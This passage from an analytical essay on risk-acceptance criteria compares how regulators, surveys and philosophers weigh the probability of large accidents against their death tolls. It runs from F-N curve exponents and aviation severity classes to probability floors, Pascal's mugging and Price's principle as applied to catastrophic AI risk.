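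Later proposals measured severity in deaths. *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1984) reviews several that make the social cost of an accident a function of N^α, where N is the number of deaths. The physicist Richard Wilson suggested N², as a judgement about how much worse it is when people die together. Ferreira and Slesin arrived at N³ from accident records, in which frequency fell roughly with the cube of the number of deaths, so accidents with ten times the deaths were about a thousand times rarer. If society has reduced accidents of each size until every size imposes the same total social cost, an accident with ten times the deaths must be about a thousand times as bad.

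That inference fails if something other than preference makes large accidents rare. Imagine a country where 1,000 car crashes a year kill one person each and one crash a year kills ten. The frequency falls with the cube of the number of deaths because cars have few seats. Griesmeyer and Okrent, in *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria* (1980), list other influences on the record: how aware the public is of a hazard, how easy and cheap it is to control, and whether the people who benefit have more political power than those at risk. They add that inferring preferences from past risks assumes that people accepted those risks, will go on accepting them, and were well informed. They consider these assumptions generally false.

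Slovic and colleagues also discuss a much milder exponent of 1.2, which Griesmeyer and Okrent proposed for a reactor decision rule. They chose it as a modest allowance for large accidents and did not infer it from data. The table shows how much the choice of exponent matters. Its last column starts from the same invented limit as before, a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of ten deaths, and treats Farmer's exponent as if it applied to deaths.

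| Exponent | Proposed by | Single deaths that weigh as much as one accident with 1,000 deaths | Limit for 1,000 deaths, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Griesmeyer and Okrent | about 4,000 | 1 in 250,000 |
| 1.5 | Farmer | about 32,000 | 1 in a million |
| 2 | Wilson | 1 million | 1 in 10 million |
| 3 | Ferreira and Slesin | 1 billion | 1 in a billion |

### How steep regulators' limits are

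The Dutch criterion for industrial sites is F = 0.001/N², where F is the chance per year of N or more deaths. It allows a 1-in-100,000 chance per year of ten or more deaths and a one-in-a-billion chance of 1,000 or more. The criterion is only a reference value, and TU Delft explains that Dutch authorities have to give reasons for accepting a site whether its risk is above or below the line.

The exponent of 2 has a mathematical source. The Dutch proposal for a nationwide limit came from an advisory committee on flood defences. It limited the expected number of deaths per year plus k times the standard deviation, which measures how widely the yearly toll varies. The limit was 100β, where β is lower for risks that people do not choose, and the committee suggested k = 3. For a site with a small probability p of an accident that kills N people, the expected toll is pN and the standard deviation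 is about N√p, which is far larger. With M independent sites, the standard deviation for the country is √M times as large. Ignoring the small expected toll, the rule becomes

k × √M × N√p ≤ 100β

and therefore

p ≤ (100β / (k√M))² / N²

With k = 3, β = 0.03 and 1,000 sites, the constant is 0.001, the value in the Dutch criterion. A committee twice as worried about large accidents could double k, which would divide the constant by four but leave the exponent at 2. The exponent follows from the decision to penalise the standard deviation and doesn't depend on how the Dutch public felt about disasters.

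The committee's rule separates hazards that a count of expected deaths treats as equal. A 1-in-100 chance of one death and a 1-in-10,000 chance of 100 deaths both have an expected harm of 0.01. Their standard deviations are about 0.1 and 1, so with k = 3 they score about 0.31 and 3.01. (TU Delft's own table gives a standard deviation of 0.1 for the larger accident as well, but that is the figure for 100 people who die independently of one another, not all at once.)

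British limits are less steep, at least where HSE's withdrawn guidance applied a slope of −1. Other rules are harder to compare because surveys often give a rule's limit at only one severity, without its slope. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which regulators' acceptable probability for 1,000 deaths ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year. The British figure for transporting dangerous substances is at the lenient end of that range, and the Swiss figure for fixed installations and tunnels is at the strict end.

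Sandia National Laboratories carried out that survey for the US Federal Railroad Administration, which wanted criteria for trains carrying natural gas. *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials* (2020) recommends two proportional limits, taken from an industry standard for gas facilities. A frequency above 0.001/N per year would be unacceptable and one below 0.00001/N acceptable, with ALARP applying in between. The report places these values in the middle of the range it examined.

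| Rule | Unacceptable above, for 1,000 deaths per year | Acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| British, transport of dangerous substances | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| British, major industrial sites (50-death limit extended at slope −1) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| American, proposed for gas on railways | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million |
| Dutch, industrial sites (reference value) | 1 in a billion | none |
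| Swiss, fixed installations and tunnels | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 billion |

The British transport rule treats a risk of 1 in a million as acceptable, while the American proposal would treat anything higher as unacceptable. Different attitudes to large accidents can explain only part of this spread. The strictest and most lenient upper limits in the table differ by a factor of 100,000. Between ten deaths and 1,000, a limit with α = 2 falls 100 times further than one with α = 1. Even if the rules that set those two limits differ by a whole unit of α, a factor of about 1,000 remains, which must come from differences in how strict the rules already are at ten deaths.

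Some of that remaining difference may reflect what each rule covers. The Dutch criterion applies to a single facility, while a transport rule may cover a long route or a whole network. The Federal Railroad Administration report rejects stating transport risk per kilometre, because a long route could then pass while a shorter one with the same expected deaths failed.

### What people choose when researchers ask them

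Regulators often explain steep limits by saying that the public fears large accidents most. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that the public seemed to accept a much greater total impact from many small accidents than from rarer, more severe ones. Slovic and colleagues tested that idea by asking several hundred students to choose between a safety rule that minimized the average number of deaths and one that did more to avert disasters. Over 70% chose the first. When the researchers made the disaster's death toll uncertain, the share choosing the second rose to about 43%.

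Someone with α = 1 would choose the lower average, so the result does not show that the students minded large accidents less than their death tolls warrant. Rheinberger and Treich describe the options differently, and say that most students preferred fewer single-death accidents, although preventing accidents with 300 deaths would have cut expected deaths by 10%. That would suggest an exponent below 1. On both accounts, most students rejected the rule that an exponent well above 1 would favour. Uncertainty matters too, because nobody knows the toll of a real disaster in advance, and people who are unsure of it may be imagining something much worse than the average.

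Most later studies reached similar results. Of the 19 results that Rheinberger and Treich tabulate, 13 show catastrophe acceptance, a preference for the option with the more variable death toll, three show aversion, and three are mixed. In a London study, Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people whether 25 to 30 deaths in one Underground accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents. 20% thought so, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. Rheinberger's own study of road accidents estimated an exponent of 0.84, at which an accident with 100 deaths counts as much as 48 accidents with one death each.

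One of the three exceptions is the 1982 study of equity and public risk, in which most subjects leaned towards catastrophe aversion. 100 of the 118 subjects would sacrifice one anonymous person to save 99 others rather than let each of the 100 face an independent 1-in-100 chance of death. But when Keller and Sarin repeated the question, 42 of 53 people preferred the independent risks. Another exception concerned nuclear power, which people dread and can't control, so the kind of accident may matter more than its size.

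Professionals seem more averse to catastrophes than the public is, though the evidence is thin. Hubert and colleagues found strong catastrophe aversion among 22 senior French administrators, who may have been thinking of their own responsibility for local safety. About 40% of Swedish administrators preferred to prevent large accidents, about 40% preferred to prevent small ones and the rest were indifferent, whereas the Swedish public preferred to prevent small ones.

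Momal asked staff at IRSN, the French nuclear safety institute, how far a reactor accident's probability would have to fall for its risk to fall by a factor of two, three, five or ten. An answer of "a hundred" for a tenfold cut in risk corresponds to α = 2. About 30% of the 37 respondents gave the same factor back each time, which corresponds to α = 1. Without these neutral answers, the averages correspond to an α of about 1.7 to 1.8 for a severe accident and 2.5 or more for one on the scale of Fukushima. But the respondents had five to ten minutes and found the questions extremely difficult. Most felt they were sitting a test, and several seem to have applied a rule such as squaring the number. The results are therefore weak evidence for any particular exponent.

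All these answers depend heavily on wording. Tversky and Kahneman described a disease expected to kill 600 people and offered two programmes. With one, exactly 400 people would die. With the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. When the outcomes were described as deaths, 78% of people chose the gamble, but when they were described as lives saved, 72% chose the certain outcome. When Druckman later stated both the deaths and the lives saved, 43% chose the certain outcome.

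The questions were also hypothetical, and most involved fewer than 1,000 deaths. People may have trouble feeling the difference between 1,000 deaths and 2,000, but that would be a poor reason to set α below 1. So the surveys undermine the claim that the public demands a steep curve. They weaken the argument from ruined institutions much less, because their questions mostly compared numbers of deaths and left out whatever else a disaster would destroy.

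### Accidents as signals, and counting indirect harm

Slovic and colleagues wanted to abandon formulas based only on N, rather than set α = 1, because an accident's effect on society depends largely on what people learn from it about future accidents. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979 killed nobody at the time, but it ruined the finances of the plant's owner, brought costly new regulation and hardened opposition to nuclear power. Like the spillway failure at Oroville, it would be given no weight by these formulas, whatever the exponent. A train crash that kills dozens may change much less, because people already understand how trains crash and don't take it as a warning about a whole technology.

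Slovic and colleagues therefore propose modelling the events that may follow an accident. The engineer Michael Faber and colleagues, like Høj, would add indirect harms to the severity instead of steepening the curve. Suppose an accident with N deaths causes indirect harm as bad as another N²/1,000 deaths. This adds 1% to the severity of an accident with ten deaths, doubles it at 1,000 deaths, and multiplies it by 101 at 100,000. A regulator applying a proportional limit to total severity would allow an annual probability of 1 in 200,000 at 1,000 deaths and about one in a billion at 100,000. If the limit is plotted against deaths alone, its slope starts close to −1 and steepens towards −2, even though the regulator weights all harm in proportion.

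Where regulators can estimate the indirect harm, adding it to N seems better than raising the exponent. It gives a reason for the extra strictness and allows a reactor and a railway to have different curves. It also makes the extra weight on deaths in large accidents easier to justify. Under N², a person who dies alone adds 1 to the total, while the hundredth person to die in an accident adds 199 (100² − 99²). Rheinberger and Treich note that many scholars object to letting the value of a safety measure depend on the fate of people it doesn't affect. This objection is much weaker if the extra 198 represents real damage to a city or an industry. A regulator who both adds that damage to N and raises the exponent counts it twice.

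The method is weakest for the disasters that most worry people who favour a steep curve. An analyst can estimate the cost of rebuilding a spillway, but not the cost of losing the courts, insurers and markets on which prices depend. An exponent above 1 may then be a reasonable way to account for harm that nobody can itemise, although the accident records and surveys don't show how large the exponent should be.

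### Keeney's equity argument for an exponent below 1

Keeney's proof that a preference for sharing risk evenly conflicts with catastrophe aversion needs only a little algebra. Let two people have independent chances p₁ and p₂ of dying, with a fixed sum s. Both die with probability p₁p₂, and exactly one dies with probability s − 2p₁p₂. If w(1) and w(2) are the weights given to one death and two deaths, the expected weight is

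w(1) × s + p₁p₂ × (w(2) − 2w(1))

Sharing the risk evenly maximizes p₁p₂. This lowers the expected weight only if w(2) is less than twice w(1), so someone who prefers even sharing must use an exponent below 1.

People seem to prefer spreading risk equally. Keller and Sarin described to 53 subjects a group of 100 islanders who each had a 15% chance of dying from a disease, and a limited supply of serum. Giving everyone a small dose would cut each person's chance to 10%. Giving it all to the 50 northerners would cut their chance to 5% and leave the southerners at 15%. The expected toll is ten deaths in both cases, but sharing the serum makes unusually high and low tolls more likely. All but one of the subjects chose to share it.

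This argument has a serious gap when applied to large accidents. Keeney assumed that people's deaths are independent, but a burst dam or an explosion kills its victims together. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich extended the result to some correlated risks, provided that moving risk from a more exposed person to a less exposed one does not make their deaths less correlated. Outside those cases, a regulator can share a risk more evenly without making a high death toll more likely. Rheinberger and Treich also point out that outcomes are most equal when either nobody dies or everybody does, so caring only about equal outcomes would mean favouring the largest catastrophes. A limit on individual risk protects the southerners more directly than an exponent below 1 would.

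### Dams that an N² limit would rule out

A practical objection to α = 2 is that it would forbid dams that societies already tolerate. At 10,000 deaths, the Bureau of Reclamation's guideline is 1 in a million per year, which is 100,000 times the Dutch industrial criterion of 1 in 100 billion.

Raising the constant C doesn't solve the problem if one curve has to cover every accident. For an N² limit to allow that dam, C must be 100, since 100/10,000² is 1 in a million. The same curve would then allow a ten-death accident once a year (100/10²), which is hardly a limit. A curve through the dam's point would allow a ten-death accident about once in 250 years with α = 1.2, and about once in 1,000 years with α = 1.

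Someone who favours N² can give each activity its own constant, as TU Delft does in its example of a polder, where C is 0.11 instead of the 0.001 for industrial sites. Even so, the polder's limit for 10,000 deaths is about one in a billion per year, around 900 times stricter than the Bureau's guideline. The objection means that anyone who proposes an N² limit for all hazards must be ready either to remove such dams or to explain why they are exempt. It doesn't prove that the dams are safe enough, since a society can be wrong to tolerate a risk.

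### Curves that fall to zero at a finite severity

If the real concern is a disaster from which society could not recover, the extra weight should grow as that point approaches, which no fixed exponent achieves. Let S be the number of deaths at which recovery becomes impossible, and let the weight of an accident be

w(N) = N / (1 − N/S)

The matching limit is p = (C/N) × (1 − N/S), the curve introduced earlier with S = 1,000. An accident with ten deaths has a weight of about 10, while one with 500 deaths has a weight of 1,000, one with 900 has 9,000 and one with 990 has 99,000. The slope on logarithmic axes is −1/(1 − N/S), so the effective α is about 1 at ten deaths, 2 at 500, 10 at 900 and 100 at 990. The curve is close to the proportional limit for small accidents, and it suits someone who thinks that ordinary deaths count equally but that the collapse of a society is a different kind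 of harm.

Engineers have a cruder version of this. TU Delft's general form of a limit line includes an optional cut-off at a maximum number of deaths, S. The line can have any slope up to S, where it stops. The smooth curve avoids this sudden step, but it still requires a value for S, as well as precise estimates of severity near S. With C = 0.01, the smooth limit is about 1 in 900,000 per year at 900 deaths and about 1 in 10 million at 990. If an engineer estimates a flood's toll at 950, give or take 50, its limit could therefore be anywhere from 1 in 900,000 per year to zero.

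## Breaks in the curve: severity classes, bans and ignored probabilities

Many safety rules use a stepped limit, with one maximum probability for each of a few severity classes. These rules don't require engineers to estimate a death toll precisely enough to tell 900 from 990, which they can seldom do.

### Severity classes in aviation

American rules for large airliners' systems have this form. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sorts possible failures into five classes by their effect on the aircraft, its crew and everyone else.

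| Class | Effect on people other than the pilots | Highest probability per flight-hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | none set |
| Minor | Discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

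The limit of one in a billion goes back to British rules first written for Concorde in the 1960s. Officials put the chance of a severe accident at about one per million flight-hours and guessed that faults in an aircraft's systems caused a tenth of such accidents, so they wanted all those faults together to cause less than one accident in 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard seemed too laborious, so they assumed that an airliner has at most 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share. The limit thus reflects an accident rate and round guesses, not a judgement of how much worse a crash is than an injury. An airliner with 300 such failures, each at its limit, would have three times the intended total risk.

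Classes suit this work because an engineer can usually tell whether a failure would prevent a safe landing, but not how many people will be aboard that day. Because data on component failures are rarely precise, the FAA may accept a calculated probability up to three times the limit in the two worst classes. The class also determines how thoroughly a failure is assessed. A minor failure may need only an appraisal of the design, while a catastrophic one normally needs a detailed analysis.

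European building standards go further and classify a structure by its use, so the designer doesn't need to estimate how many people a failure would kill. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* lists yearly targets for structural failure of about 1 in 74,000 for farm buildings that people do not normally enter, 1 in 780,000 for homes and offices, and 1 in 10 million for grandstands and concert halls.

Severity classes cause problems at their boundaries. A failure that would kill one airline passenger has a limit of 1 in 10 million per flight-hour, while a failure that would kill anywhere from two to several hundred has a limit of 1 in a billion. Over a billion flight-hours, a failure exactly at its limit would cause on average 100 deaths if it killed one passenger each time, two deaths if it killed two, and 500 if it killed 500. Taken literally as a weighting, these limits imply that two deaths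 are a hundred times as bad as one and just as bad as 500, which hardly anyone believes.

A manufacturer also has a strong reason to argue that a failure belongs one class lower, where the limit is a hundred times looser. Reclassifying a catastrophic failure would also avoid the FAA's rule that, with narrow exceptions, no single fault may lead to a catastrophe, however improbable the fault is. The FAA also does not accept a calculated probability of one in a billion as sufficient if experience shows that the failure can happen.

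Splitting a failure into parts is another way to loosen a limit. If an engineer divided one catastrophic failure into ten causes and allowed each one in a billion, the total would be ten times the limit. The FAA expects engineers to add up every combination of faults that leads to the same failure. In its worked example, seven combinations add up to about 2.2 in a billion, which meets the limit only because of the factor of three.

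The number of severity classes is also a choice. FAA guidance from 1982 had only three, with a single middle class for the failures now divided into major and hazardous. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) added the separate hazardous class to the American regulation.

A regulator who wants severity classes to approximate a smooth curve can set each class's limit by the worst harm in it. Under the invented proportional limit, every accident with 10 to 100 deaths would have the limit for 100 deaths, 1 in 10,000 per year. The stepped rule would be up to ten times stricter than the curve and never looser. But this method requires every class to have an upper bound, and the most severe class usually has none, in AI laws as in aviation.

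### Hong Kong's line at 1,000 deaths

The best-known severity cut-off is milder than it looks, because it sets a very low limit rather than a limit of zero. It appears in the Hong Kong Planning Department's risk guidelines for sites that store dangerous materials, such as liquefied gas, chlorine and explosives. To avoid disasters with more than 1,000 deaths, the guidelines' F-N diagram has a vertical line at that number. The line runs down to a frequency of one in a billion per year, where the diagram ends. Adding such a line to the invented proportional curve, which allows 1 in 100,000 at 1,000 deaths, would lower the limit by a factor of 10,000 in one step. Assessments of individual projects, such as one published by the Hong Kong Environmental Protection Department, apply the same line.

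The cut-off makes practical sense because the number of people a gas store could kill depends on how much gas it holds and how many people live nearby, and officials can measure and control both. They can require a smaller stock, have the tanks moved within the site, or refuse permission for housing in the surrounding zone. If the worst possible leak can no longer kill 1,000 people, the operator has met the cut-off without having to prove that an accident has a probability as low as one in a billion.

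The line can still give odd results. A new tower block may push a plant over it even if the plant itself has not changed. Two stores that could each kill 600 people both avoid the cut-off if officials assess them separately, while a single store that could kill 1,200 does not. Yet one earthquake could destroy both of the smaller stores. Hong Kong's officials have allowed for such cases by treating the guidelines as a way to focus decisions. Officials can go against them only with senior approval.

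### Harms that no benefit can outweigh

A limit of zero is a different kind of rule, because it holds however improbable the harm and however large the benefits. Its defenders usually rely on lexical priority, named after the way dictionaries order words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. On this view, it is wrong to kill an innocent person to spare others a mild headache, no matter how many others there are. *How to Model Lexical Priority* (Martin Smith, 2025) uses this stock example throughout.

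The view is most attractive when the outcomes are certain. If every harm has a finite weight and headaches add up, some number of headaches outweighs a death. By the same reasoning, some amount of convenience from a new technology would justify knowingly destroying a city. Anyone who thinks no amount would justify it has accepted a lexical priority. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, finds versions of the idea in Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that knowingly punishing an innocent person is always wrong, and Derek Parfit, who suggested that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for the loss of Mozart's music. Parfit's version is closer to a severity cut-off, since it ranks outcomes rather than forbidding a kind of act.

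Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argue against absolute prohibitions on the grounds that people rarely make real decisions with certainty. In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot the skier. Nobody can tell whether the skier is doing it on purpose. Someone who believes that intentionally killing an innocent person is always wrong must then say how sure the rescuer has to be that the skier is guilty.

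If the prohibition applies whenever there is any chance of innocence, it forbids nearly everything, because almost any act has some chance of being the forbidden kind. Huemer's example is a strict duty to keep promises, which would rule out every action, since any of them might break a forgotten promise. Similarly, a regulator who set the acceptable probability of 1,000 deaths at zero would have to close every dam above a large town, because no inspection can reduce the probability of a breach to zero. A prohibition that applied only to certainties would hardly ever apply, so there would be little point in having it.

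Giving the forbidden harm an infinite weight does not help, because any positive chance multiplied by infinity is infinite. Martin Smith describes a doctor who must choose between three medicines for a fatal disease. Their chances of killing the patient are 20%, 1% and 1 in 100 million. With an infinite weight on killing the patient, the three options are equally bad and the doctor may choose any of them.

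Smith, building on work by Chad Lee-Stronach, fixes this by scoring each option on two separate scales. He compares the chances of death first, and counts headaches only if those are equal. The doctor must then choose the safest medicine. But under this rule it is still wrong to drive to the pharmacy for a friend's painkillers, because the drive has a small chance of killing someone. So Smith also lets the decision-maker ignore small enough risks, and he would define "small enough" by how abnormal the event would be, not by its probability. His ban is workable only because it comes with a floor, as Hong Kong's cut-off does.

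### Two permitted acts that are forbidden together

The remaining option is a threshold, so that the prohibition applies only when the probability of breaking it is high enough. Suppose a rescuer may shoot if the chance that the skier is innocent is no more than 5%. Two skiers are now about to set off separate avalanches, each above ten people, and each skier has a 4% chance of being innocent. The rescuer may shoot either one, whether or not the other is shot. But if the two chances are independent, the chance of killing at least one innocent person by shooting both is

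1 − 0.96² = 0.0784

or about 8%, so shooting both is forbidden. The rescuer has to let ten people die, although each rescue was permissible by itself.

Repeated risks add up under any rule, as they do for companies that release many AI models, but a rule based on expected harm creates no paradox. Each shot carries 0.04 expected innocent deaths and the two together carry 0.08, but each shot is still judged by weighing its own expected deaths against the ten lives it saves. The threshold causes the paradox because benefits can no longer outweigh the harm once the threshold is crossed.

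Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) reply in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty* that a prohibition may rest on the objections each individual is entitled to make. Each skier can object to a 4% chance of being wrongly killed. Shooting the other skier does not raise that chance, so neither has a stronger objection when the rescuer shoots both. If the 5% threshold applies to each person separately, both shots are allowed and the paradox disappears.

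Huemer accepts that this helps, but shows that it can forbid a small expected harm while allowing a far larger one. Joe, a soldier in a just war, can end it in any of three ways, each of which would save many more lives than it took. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian. He can bomb a building with 500 people inside, with a 10% chance that all of them are innocent. Or he can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. If nobody may face more than a 10% chance of being wrongly killed, Joe may not shoot the brother but may destroy a city. The expected number of innocent deaths is about 0.1 for shooting the brother, 50 for bombing the building and one million for destroying a city.

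This objection is serious for anyone who wants to limit large disasters. If a technology might kill everyone, each person's chance of dying in the disaster equals the chance that it happens. Used alone, HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 per year for a member of the public would permit a 1-in-10,000 chance per year that everyone dies. A per-person limit protects individuals from unfair treatment, but it cannot replace a limit on how many die at once.

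Another reply applies the threshold to whole plans. The rescuer may then shoot either skier, but may not follow a plan of shooting both. Huemer objects that no large criminal justice system could pass this test. Suppose the threshold is 1%, and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is 1 in 100,000, a thousand times lower. If a million convictions each carry that chance, about ten innocent people go to prison, and the chance of convicting no innocent people is about 1 in 22,000. Someone must also decide whose acts count. If each juror has a personal allowance, a juror who once convicted a defendant with a 4% chance of innocence may need 99% certainty in the next trial, while a new juror needs only 95%.

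These results are absurd for juries but less so for regulators. The Dutch flood committee's national limit also makes what each plant may do depend on how many others there are. A regulator can announce each plant's share in advance and raise the total if the benefits justify it. An absolutist can't raise the total, because on the absolutist's view no benefit justifies crossing the threshold.

Some absolutists forbid only intentional harm and allow harm that is a foreseen side effect. Huemer doubts that this settles the skier case, because shooting someone who may be innocent is intentional however likely they are to be innocent. A ban on intentional harm would not cover industrial accidents such as a dam burst, because hardly anyone intends them.

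Thresholds also look arbitrary. Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, asks why 27% should be harmless and 28% strictly forbidden, and derives a threshold from a principle that most decision theorists accept. Suppose someone has tickets to a game but may have promised to spend the afternoon painting a friend's house. Keeping a promise ranks above any ordinary pleasure, and breaking one ranks below any ordinary disappointment. If the chance of having promised is p, painting has a chance p of keeping a promise and otherwise means a dull afternoon. The game has a chance p of breaking a promise and otherwise means a pleasant afternoon. Once p reaches one half, painting is at least as likely as the game to achieve at least any given level of value, and more likely for some levels, so no attitude to risk can justify choosing the game.

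So the threshold in the simplest case is 50%. It isn't arbitrary, but it is far too high for a safety limit, because it prohibits only acts that are at least as likely as not to break the rule.

Huemer would give up lexical priority. If a harm that is certain counts against an act with some finite weight W, a probability p of the same harm counts with weight p × W. This is the proportional rule again, and W can be as large as anyone can defend. A regulator can then treat the loss of a city as worse than any benefit likely to be offered, without claiming that no conceivable benefit could outweigh it. This seems to express most people's horror of such losses better than lexical priority does.

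### Pascal's mugging and the case for a floor

Finite weights raise a different worry, that a far-fetched possibility of an enormous harm could dominate every decision. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in a 2007 blog post, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned it into a dialogue in 2009. In Bostrom's version, an unarmed mugger promises Pascal a huge reward for his wallet. Pascal is almost sure that the man is lying, but the mugger can raise the promised reward until the expected value favours handing over the wallet. The same reasoning applies to threats. If Pascal sees a one-in-a-trillion chance that a stranger can kill as many people as he likes, a threat to kill a quadrillion people brings the expected toll to 1,000 deaths.

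Counting only people now alive limits any threat to eight billion deaths, and at a probability of one in a trillion the expected toll is 0.008 deaths. The full problem remains for anyone who also counts future generations, as some do when they weigh human extinction.

Ignoring every probability below a fixed floor defeats Pascal's mugger, however large the stakes he claims. In the eighteenth century the French naturalist Buffon proposed a floor of 1 in 10,000, his estimate of the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within the next day, a risk such men ignore. If regulators ignored yearly probabilities below Buffon's figure, they would have to drop most of their limits for large accidents, including the whole of the Bureau of Reclamation's guideline for dams that could kill more than ten people.

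Two philosophers have recently given more careful arguments for ignoring small probabilities. Nicholas Smith argued in 2014 that no practical standard can demand infinite precision. A carpenter cuts a board to within some tolerance, and on Smith's view a rational person may likewise ignore outcomes below some probability, which can differ between decisions. Bradley Monton argued in 2019 that people who always maximise expected value may needlessly end up poor or close to death by pursuing prizes they will almost certainly never win. Each person has only one life, so they cannot count on playing long enough for rare wins to make up for the losses.

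Monton's argument is weaker for a government than for a gambler. A regulator makes thousands of decisions that affect millions of people over decades, so it faces something close to a long run, at least for harms that a society can survive. Smith's argument also applies to regulators, but it supports ignoring probabilities only below a threshold so low that ignoring them makes no practical difference. For a harm that could kill everyone, that threshold would have to be very low.

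### What a floor costs

A probability floor of one in a million per year can exclude a hazard just below it that would kill everyone, even though the expected toll is nearly 8,000 deaths per year. A hazard just above the floor would still count if it would kill 10,000 people, with an expected toll of about 0.01 deaths per year.

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that no redesign removes this kind of problem entirely. In a version of their example, a dying person is sure of one more year of happy life and receives a series of offers. Each offer multiplies the extra years by ten and the chance of getting them by 0.999. Each looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the chance of getting anything is about 2 in 10²². To avoid that result, the person must either refuse a tenfold gain at some point because of a trivial loss of probability, or deny that if each offer is better than the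 one before, the last is better than the first. Otherwise they must accept the whole series, which is what a floor was meant to prevent.

Hayden Wilkinson argues that accepting the gamble is the least bad choice. He finds that, among other problems, refusing may make a person's decisions depend on beliefs about remote events that those decisions can't affect, such as how well life went in ancient Egypt. This is a strong objection to a floor as a principle of rational choice, but it matters less to an official who uses a floor to decide which reports to read.

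Petra Kosonen has raised a problem that does concern officials. In her example, an asteroid is heading for Earth and many defence systems each have a tiny chance of stopping it. With a million independent systems, each with a one-in-a-million chance, launching them all gives about a 63% chance of success. But if every operator ignores probabilities below 1 in 100,000, nobody launches and the asteroid hits. Likewise, if a million operators each ignore a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, they will probably cause at least one.

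Whether a risk falls below a floor also depends on how someone describes the hazard. If a disaster has a probability of five in a million and can come about in ten equally likely ways, each way has a probability of 0.5 in a million. An analyst with a floor of one in a million would count the disaster as a single item but ignore it if it were listed as ten. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, discusses this problem as "partition sensitivity", and also discusses the scope for manipulating thresholds. An analyst could easily hide a risk of 1 in 10,000 per year by setting a floor of one in a million per day, because the daily risk is only about 1 in 3.65 million.

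Regulators can avoid the worst of this by applying the floor to the total yearly probability of a harm, across all causes and operators. This extends the FAA's approach to combinations of faults from one aircraft to a whole industry. But it requires someone to estimate the total, which the floor was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Price's principle

A probability threshold that falls as the stakes rise accounts for severity, unlike a flat floor. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) states that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was responding to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday because AI already poses risks today. Price argues that wrongly dismissing a warning of catastrophe does far more harm than wrongly heeding it, so those who want to dismiss the concern carry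 the heavier burden of proof.

The principle excludes any fixed floor but does not determine the curve, since limits with α = 0.5, 1 and 3 all satisfy it. Price suggests only one number, and it is very loose. From about 100,000 commercial flights a day and three serious accidents a year, he gets roughly one accident per 10 million flights, which he calls a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight, but if the bound applied to each year, it would permit 800 expected deaths per year.

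Price considers the objection that his principle would forbid almost anything that somebody claims could cause a large enough disaster. He calls this reasonable, and says any practical answer must rely on the expertise of the people who raise the alarm. But he thinks the objection hardly applies to AI, because the claimed probabilities of disaster are "very far from tiny". Pascal's mugging involves a probability so small that only an absurdly large harm can make it matter. A one-in-a-hundred chance of killing everyone would exceed every limit curve discussed so far, including one with a floor at Buffon's 1 in 10,000.

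This reply succeeds if the claimed probabilities deserve to be taken seriously. A mugger could also claim that his threat has a 10% chance of being real, and Pascal would be right not to believe him. Price takes the concern about AI seriously because some leading AI scientists share it, though he acknowledges that others of similar standing don't. He also recalls the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100 per launch. A floor of 1 in 10,000 would have let the managers ignore the risk, even though their engineers' estimate was well above that floor.

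The reply also works better for AI as a whole than for single decisions. Suppose the total risk is 1%, spread evenly over 10 million decisions by developers, users and officials. Each decision then contributes about one in a billion, and everyone could treat their own share as negligible. Price's principle gives the right answer only if it is applied to the combined risk.

### Which breaks need a moral premise

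Severity classes are an administrative convenience. A regulator with perfect, free information could replace them with the curve they approximate, so the steps need no moral premise beyond those behind the curve. Hong Kong's cut-off at 1,000 deaths can be defended in the same way, as a crude means of keeping people away from chemicals when nobody can verify very small probabilities. But if officials would keep the cut-off even after learning that the true chance was one in a trillion, they would need to argue that nothing could justify risking such a disaster.

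Probability floors, below which hazards are ignored, divide in the same way. An analyst who skips hazards below one in a billion because studying them costs more than it could save is making a practical judgement, and should look again if the possible harm turns out to be larger. Someone who knows for certain that a project has a one-in-ten-million chance per year of killing everyone, and ignores it purely because the probability is small, is disregarding 800 expected deaths a year. Justifying that requires a premise about rational or moral choice, since the effort saved is not enough, and Beckstead and Thomas have shown how much anyone who adopts such a premise has to give up.

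## Letting the benefits decide how much probability is acceptable

Suppose a project has a one-in-ten-million chance per year of killing everyone, or 800 expected deaths a year, but prevents 10,000 deaths a year from disease. Someone who counts expected deaths would approve it but reject a project with the same risk that only makes advertising more effective. The probability and severity of harm are the same, so anyone who judges the two projects differently must think the limit should depend on more than severity.

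Economists usually express this view as a rule. An activity should proceed if

p × L < B

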